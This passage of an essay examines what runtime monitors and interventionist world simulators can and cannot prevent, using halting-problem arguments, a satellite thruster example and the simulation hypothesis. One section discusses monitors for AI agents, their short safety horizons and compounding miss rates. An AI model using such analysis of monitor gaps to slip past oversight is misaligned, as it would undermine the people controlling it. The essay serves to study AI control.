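| 100 | 10 | Yes |

A look-ahead of 99 steps is no better than none, because the monitor sees the collision just after the launch.

Simulating even 100 steps ahead may be impractical. If the on-board program reads one bit from a sensor at each step, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sequences of readings. The monitor can cover many of them at once with abstract interpretation, but it may then block harmless launches. It also needs the space station's future position, which it can't get from the program's text.

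No fixed look-ahead is enough for every program. For any k, an on-board program could fire the thruster k + 1 steps after the launch. If there is no limit on the delay, the on-board program can run a machine M on an input w and fire the thruster once M halts, so the launch leads to a collision exactly when M halts on w. A monitor that blocked all the harmful launches and no others would solve the halting problem. This is HaltHarm again, but now the last chance to intervene comes before the computation starts, so exact control does require the impossible prediction.

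There are other ways to prevent the collision. As in proof-carrying code, the monitor could block every launch that doesn't come with a proof that the satellite will stay clear of the station. The builders could make the on-board computer shut down permanently 100 steps after launch, so a 100-step look-ahead would cover every possible on-board firing. Or they could fit a receiver, so the monitor could block the thruster at step 110 without simulating the 99 steps before it. Either change to the satellite would still let the builders use any on-board program.

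### Can anyone contain harm?

AI agents are language models that use tools such as web browsers and write and run code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) claims that their safety "cannot be decided, certified, or enforced *a posteriori*", although it allows that some of this remains possible under finite constraints. The claim about enforcement is too strong if it is meant to cover every safety property. The two-state monitor works as well on an agent that writes its own code as on any other program, provided that the agent can read files and send messages only through the monitor.

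*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves impossibility results about agents and also describes a more specific result, by a researcher named Ray, about a gate that checks each of an agent's tool calls before allowing it. The gate can enforce a safety policy if some run complies with the policy and the gate can recognise which partial runs are still acceptable.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that current runtime monitors for agents guarantee safety only for the next step or a short horizon, so in the satellite example their k is small. It also finds that no current system reliably extends safety from individual actions to whole tasks at scale.

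If a monitor sometimes misses a harmful step, the risk also grows with the length of the task. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of runtime safety for agents, uses a union bound, by which the risk of the whole task is at most the sum of the risks of its steps. If each step has at most a one in a million chance of causing harm, a task of 10,000 steps has at most a 1% chance.

Premise 1 is therefore false for harm that a monitor can recognise and prevent at the last moment. It is true for harm that follows an irreversible act after an unlimited delay, but only if the monitor must block every harmful act and nothing else. If the monitor may also block some harmless acts, it can block every irreversible act that nobody has shown to be safe, and no theorem about programs rules this out.

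How much useful behavior a cautious monitor must block depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A program that has read a secret file can often do its work without sending messages, so blocking its messages often loses little. Keeping an AI system from ever giving advice that hurts someone would mean blocking far more useful behavior. The same medical advice can help one patient and injure another, and the injury may appear years later. No test of an answer's text can reliably tell these cases apart, so a monitor that ruled out the injury would have to block nearly all medical advice.

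## Applying the tests to a simulator that intervenes

Someone running a simulated world has far more control over it than a runtime monitor has over a program. Everything in the world is data on the simulator's computer, so the simulator can pause, copy, edit or restart the world. An interventionist simulator uses these powers in response to what happens in the world, or to what would happen without intervention.

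The claim to test is that even a simulator that intervenes can't handle all counterfactuals, because it can't predict the results of every choice its inhabitants might make. The claim has no standard published version, so the argument below is a reconstruction.

### A bell that rings if a machine halts

Let E be an event that the simulator cares about, such as the ringing of a particular bell. The inhabitants know how to build computers, and one of them connects a computer to the bell:

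```
program Device(M, w):
    run M on w
    ring the bell
```

M can be any Turing machine and w any input. If nobody else touches the bell, it rings exactly when M halts on w. Each choice of M and w gives a different device that the inhabitants might build, so each is a counterfactual for the simulator to handle.

Device is HaltHarm with a bell in place of the harm, so no program can take a full description of any such world and always correctly report whether the bell will ever ring.

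The reasoning is correct if the simulated world gives the device as much time and memory as M needs, and if the simulator can do no more than an algorithm can. But it only shows that the simulator can't foresee everything. "Handling" a counterfactual could also mean having a suitable response ready if it occurs, which is often much easier. A chess program has a reply to every legal position, although nobody has listed the positions or knows how all the games would end.

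### Can anyone run a world at all?

The argument assumes that the simulator can at least run the world. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, deny this for our universe. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system with finitely many axioms and mechanical rules of inference. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements in such a theory's language have no proof in it. Faizal and colleagues take these statements to correspond to physical facts, for example about the exact microscopic states of black holes. They add a "truth predicate", a non-algorithmic rule that certifies truths the axioms can't prove. They conclude that the universe can't be a simulation, because any simulation is an algorithm and would leave these truths out.

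Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that running a world doesn't require proving everything true of it. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every tick, a cell with three living neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with two keeps its state, and any other cell dies or stays dead. Some patterns on an unlimited grid work as computers that can run any program, so no algorithm can decide for every pattern whether it will ever settle down. But working out the next tick only requires counting each cell's living neighbours and applying the rules. A commenter in the forum thread *Universe can't be a simulation?* had made the same objection a month earlier. *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation*, a newsletter article, likewise points out that a simulator doesn't need a list of axioms that proves every truth about its world.

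Undecidability would prevent a simulation only if nature had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next. Redden says nobody has shown that such a process is physically possible. He gives the Church-Turing thesis as the reason, but the physical version of the thesis is the claim that no such process exists, so it can't be evidence for that claim. Aaronson argues in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* that anyone who thinks no computer could simulate the observable universe, even in principle, has to reject the thesis and should explain how nature computes the uncomputable. He estimates that the simulation would take about 2^(10^122) steps, though he accepts that a critic could call the quantum gravity ideas behind this estimate speculative.

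Faizal and colleagues do suppose that nature contains something non-algorithmic, because they say that their truth predicate would be "actualized in nature". If it is, their conclusion follows, but they offer weak evidence that it is. They cite undecidable problems in physics, such as whether a quantum system has a gap between its lowest energy levels. Undecidability rules out a general method for solving such a problem across an infinite family of systems, but each system can still follow its laws without anyone having that method. They also cite an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can see truths no algorithm can prove. The program U poses a difficulty for this view, because we could recognise U as harmless only by assuming that the theory it searches is sound.

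They also misstate a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The theorem is about statements that a particular string has no short description, but they present it as saying that a theory can't settle any statement above a certain level of complexity. That claim is false, because if n is a random number with a billion digits, "n = n" is an extremely complex statement but is trivial to prove.

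### Which universes can run which

In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute works out conditions under which one universe can simulate another. He models a universe as a computer and its environment, which change together in discrete, deterministic steps. Universe V simulates universe V′ if, for any starting state of V′ and any later time, V can be set up so that its computer works out the state of V′ at that time and then stops.

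Wolpert proves that V can simulate V′ under two assumptions:

- An algorithm can compute how V′ develops from any starting state.
- V can contain a computer that runs any program.

If a single universe meets both conditions, the recursion theorem implies that it can simulate itself, including the computer running the simulation. According to the abstract of the journal version, reproduced in Complexity Digest's *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025), we might be running the simulation we live in, and both copies of us would be equally real. But such a computer couldn't warn us of future events, because it needs more than a year to compute the state of its own universe a year ahead.

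Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets either condition, and he excludes universes whose computers can do more than a Turing machine. He then uses Rice's theorem to show that several questions about simulation are undecidable. For example, no algorithm can decide for every universe U whether a given universe V can simulate U, or whether U can simulate itself.

These results are less restrictive than they sound. The proofs represent a universe by a program that computes how it develops. But a program that fails to halt on some inputs doesn't describe any universe, and no algorithm can pick out all the programs that do. If V can run any program, then by Wolpert's theorem it can simulate every universe with computable laws. So once we know that a program describes a universe, we know that V can simulate it. Another question on Wolpert's list is whether a universe gets from one given state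 to another in a given time. For such a program, we can answer this by simulating that length of time. Questions about a universe's whole future, such as whether the bell ever rings, remain undecidable even when we know its laws.

Wolpert also suggests that our universe might simulate itself accurately only up to some future date, when the two versions of us would diverge. He says his impossibility results mean we can never be sure that this isn't so. But those results rule out a method that works for every universe. People who knew the laws of their own universe might still be able to prove something about it.

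His definition of simulation lets the beings who run the computer overwrite its program or switch it off, but his theorems don't cover what they could achieve by doing so.

### Waiting until the last moment

If the simulator just wants the bell never to ring, it can run the world like this:

```
program Guard(world):
    repeat for ever:
        work out the next state of the world
        if the bell rings in that state then
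            change the state so that it does not
        move the world into that state
```

Guard is a runtime monitor, so it works for every device the inhabitants could build, whether or not M halts. It covers infinitely many counterfactuals in a few lines of code because it handles each one only if it arises.

Unlike an ordinary monitor, a simulator can also pause the simulated world, because each tick happens only when the simulator computes it. It could run for a century between two ticks without anyone inside noticing. It could also have prevented the satellite collision at step 110 without a radio receiver, by editing the thruster directly.

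A guard may not be enough if the simulator wants to stay hidden. Some last-moment interventions can pass as natural, since a bell that fails to ring might just be rusty. But stopping an asteroid in mid-air just before it hits a city would look like a miracle, while a slight nudge ten years earlier would have gone unnoticed. To stay hidden, the simulator sometimes has to act early, which seems to require a forecast.

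### Going back and trying again

A simulator can use saved copies of the world instead of a forecast. *Causal Universes* (Yudkowsky, 2012) explains how a computer could simulate a world whose inhabitants can travel back in time and change the past. The computer saves the state of the universe every nanosecond. When someone leaves at nine o'clock to travel back to eight, it loads the state from eight, adds the traveller and continues from there. The computer carries out these steps one after another, even though the inhabitants see a loop in time.

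The simulator can deal with the asteroid in the same way. It lets the asteroid hit the city, restores the state from ten years earlier and nudges the asteroid. If the laws are deterministic, it doesn't have to save every state, because it can reconstruct any moment from the starting state and a list of its own changes.

Yudkowsky points out that restoring an earlier moment erases everything that happened after it, which he considers the same as killing everyone in that world. A reader objected that the ordinary passage of time also replaces people with slightly different versions of themselves. But in ordinary time the later versions remember the earlier ones and carry on their lives, whereas the people in the discarded ten years have no successors. Going back therefore removes the disaster from the surviving history, but the people in the discarded history still experienced it.

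The first nudge might also fail, or cause some other disaster. Suppose the simulator has a list of changes it could make at the restored moment. It tries the first and lets the world run. If a disaster follows, it restores the world and tries the second, and so on. If at least one change on the list leads to a future without disasters, the simulator reaches such a change after finitely many attempts and never has to restore the world again. But it can't be sure that it has reached one, because a disaster might still happen later.

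### Intervening only when necessary

To interfere as little as possible, the simulator might adopt this rule: on the day the inhabitants build a device, it removes the device if it would otherwise ring the bell, and leaves it alone if it wouldn't. Following this rule without ever going back would require deciding the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so the original claim is correct for this rule.

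With saved states, the simulator can get the same result by trial and error. It leaves each new device alone, and if the device ever rings the bell, the simulator goes back to the day the inhabitants built the device and removes it. In the surviving history of a world with only one device, the device disappears on its first day if M halts and stays in place if M runs for ever, as the rule requires.

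The inhabitants can't use this to solve the halting problem. They might build a device that runs the Goldbach program and find it still there the next morning. If this history survives, the program never halts and Goldbach's conjecture is true. But the device would also still be there in a history that the simulator will discard in a thousand years, when the bell rings. Neither the inhabitants nor the simulator can tell which kind of history this is. If the device has vanished, the inhabitants can conclude that the program halts, but they could also have learned that by running a search.

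### Recognising a belief among particles

Guard has to recognise a ringing bell, which is easy. In a 2012 internet forum discussion, one commenter proposed a simulator that would detect computations close to discovering that their world was simulated, go back to a safe point and restart them with different inputs. Such computations are much harder to recognise than a ringing bell.

Another commenter objected that this confuses syntax with semantics. The simulator can see what a computation does, but whether the computation counts as a "discovery" depends on what it means, and the simulator would have to know every possible meaning. The first commenter replied that the simulator could monitor beliefs instead. For example, it could wait until half of all AI researchers believed they lived in a simulation, then trace their reasons and restart from an earlier point. The critic answered that a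 world made of particles has no separate beliefs in it, so the simulator would have to recognise every arrangement of atoms that might amount to one. The first commenter thought that nobody would write a simulation as an unstructured mass of particles, and that it would have modules for people, with parts for their beliefs. He admitted that creating these modules as the world developed would be tricky.

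The critic is right that this is difficult, but the reason is that nobody knows how to define belief in terms of particles, not that the question is undecidable. Whether half of all researchers hold a belief today is a question about the present state of the world, which is finite if the simulator can store it. If holding a belief means being disposed to express it when asked, the simulator can copy each researcher, ask the copy and run it for one minute, so the test always finishes. The reply about modules avoids the problem of defining belief only if the simulator keeps track of people and their beliefs directly. In a world that runs on particles alone, the simulator would need a test that is sometimes wrong.

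Such a simulator can tolerate mistakes. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary rerun. If it misses a discovery, it can still go back once the discovery is widely known. A third commenter argued that any alarm coarser than individual atoms would leave gaps the inhabitants could use to do science unnoticed. That may be true, but if the simulator ever notices them, it can go back to before they found the gap.

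The simulator could also watch for experiments that test whether we live in a simulation. In 2012 the University of Washington announced that its physicists had thought of a possible test. The philosopher Preston Greene discusses the risk that simulators would respond to such research by ending the world.

A simulator could run an encrypted world without being able to recognise what happens in it. Wolpert considers a simulator that uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. If the simulator lost the key, it could keep the world running but couldn't find the bell in it, so Guard would be useless. The inhabitants can't easily use encryption to hide from their simulator, because it can read any key they keep in their world.

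### Choosing a world one understands

A simulator also chooses which world to run. Another online discussion considered whether a superintelligent AI could tell that its senses were being fed false data. One commenter argued that a creator good enough to fool such an AI wouldn't need to test it in a simulation. He said a good enough programmer would consider only programs whose behaviour they could work out in advance, so Rice's theorem wouldn't stop them. Another commenter replied that intelligence makes no difference, since an undecidable problem is undecidable for everyone. He suggested a better version of the argument, in which the creator builds a program it knows to be safe rather than inspecting an arbitrary one. The first commenter said he had meant to include this.

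A third participant asked why a creator that could build a convincing world should also be able to prove things about the minds in it. Proving those things might be much harder than building the world, and nothing in computability theory rules this out.

Commenters also disagreed about whether almost all programs are impossible to understand without running them. One claimed that the understandable ones have "measure zero", meaning that a randomly chosen program has no chance of being one. Another pointed out that programs form an infinite list, so there is no way to choose among all of them with equal probability. Wolpert makes the same point about universes. In any case, a creator doesn't choose its world at random.

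The argument from careful design works for the laws of a world, but not for everything that happens under them. The rules of the Game of Life fit in three lines and are easy to understand, yet no algorithm can predict the long-term future of every pattern. If a simulator chooses a world in which people can build computers, those people can run programs that the simulator would never have chosen.

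The simulator can still prove some things about everything its inhabitants could do. In the Game of Life, a change to one cell can affect only that cell and its neighbours at the next tick, so its effects spread by at most one cell per tick. If a bell is 1,000 cells away from the inhabitants, nothing they do can ring it within 999 ticks. The simulator can prove this without running any of their possible choices. It could also choose laws under which the bell can't ring at all.

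### Forty choices

In a finite world, as on any finite machine, the simulator can in principle find out whether the bell will ever ring by running the world until it halts or returns to an earlier state, but this could take far too long.

Forecasts over a limited period are also decidable, but there may be very many of them. Suppose the simulator forecasts the next year, during which the inhabitants will make 40 yes-or-no decisions. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 × 10^12, possible sequences of decisions, and each needs its own run. If a run takes one second, the whole set takes almost 35,000 years.

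Saving states reduces the work, because two histories that differ only in the last decision are identical until then, and the simulator can compute the shared part once. If it ran every history separately, it would compute 40 × 2^40, or about 4.4 × 10^13, stretches of time between decisions. By branching from saved states, it computes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2^40, or about 2.2 × 10^12, a twentieth as many. But a 41st decision would still double the number of histories.

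A simulator that waits for the inhabitants to make each decision before responding needs to compute only 40 stretches. The huge number comes from also computing what would follow from all the decisions they won't make.

The simulator could save more time by leaving out details that don't seem to matter. *Computational irreducibility challenges the simulation* questions whether this would give reliable forecasts, because small differences can grow into large ones. A cautious simulator could still track a range of possibilities, as an abstract interpreter does, and treat the bell as a danger whenever it can't rule out a ring. It would then sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

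### Telling the inhabitants what will happen

So far, the simulator has not announced its forecasts. If it announces one, the announcement may change what happens. The simulator then needs a forecast that comes true when announced.

Yudkowsky uses a tiny version of the Game of Life to show what finding such a history involves. The world is a 4-by-4 grid that lasts three ticks. He changes the rules so that one cell on tick 2 takes its state from the same cell on tick 3. The computer can no longer calculate the ticks in order, because ticks 2 and 3 depend on each other. It can instead list every possible history and discard those that break the rules. A history takes 3 × 16 = 48 bits, so there are 2^48, or about 2.8 × 10^14, candidates. Yudkowsky considers this search practical for a cluster of ordinary processors, but it would be hopeless for a world large enough to contain people.

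The rules may also allow more than one history. If the special cell has exactly two living neighbours on tick 2, it keeps its state on tick 3, so it can consistently be alive on both ticks or dead on both.

If we change the rule again so that the cell's state on tick 2 is the opposite of its state on tick 3, no history is consistent, because the cell also has to keep its state from tick 2 to tick 3. A person who hears a forecast of their next choice and does the opposite creates the same problem. No simulator, however powerful, can give such a person a correct forecast, but it can make one without revealing it.

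### A simulator with an oracle

The argument about the bell assumes that the simulator can do no more than an algorithm can. But the simulator's own universe might have different laws that allow a device to determine, instantly and correctly, whether any ordinary program halts. Logicians call such a device a halting oracle.

With an oracle, the simulator can tell in advance whether Device(M, w) will ring the bell. It writes a program that runs the world until the bell rings, and asks the oracle whether this program halts. If the program halts, the simulator removes the device on its first day. It can therefore follow the rule of intervening only when necessary without going back.

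But now the inhabitants have an oracle too. To find out whether M halts on w, they build the device and check the next morning whether it is still there. This time the simulator never discards a history, so they don't have to worry that theirs will be discarded. By building one small device for each question, they can run any program the simulator can run, including programs that consult the oracle.

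Suppose they learn what method the simulator uses to decide which devices to remove. They build a large device that applies this method to its own description, building small devices whenever the method consults the oracle. It then does the opposite of what would justify the verdict:

```
program Rebel:
    r = the text of Rebel
    if the simulator's method says "remove r" then
        never ring the bell
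    else
        ring the bell
```

If the simulator leaves Rebel alone, Rebel rings the bell. If the simulator removes Rebel, it removes a device that would never have rung the bell. The simulator breaks its rule either way. This is the diagonal argument from the halting problem, except that every program may consult a halting oracle.

A stronger oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that use the first oracle, would let the simulator deal with Rebel. But under its rule for these new devices, the simulator would also give the inhabitants the stronger oracle, and they could use it to build a new Rebel. The same problem recurs with each stronger oracle. A simulator that only runs Guard avoids this problem because it can let Rebel finish its calculation and silence the bell at the last moment.
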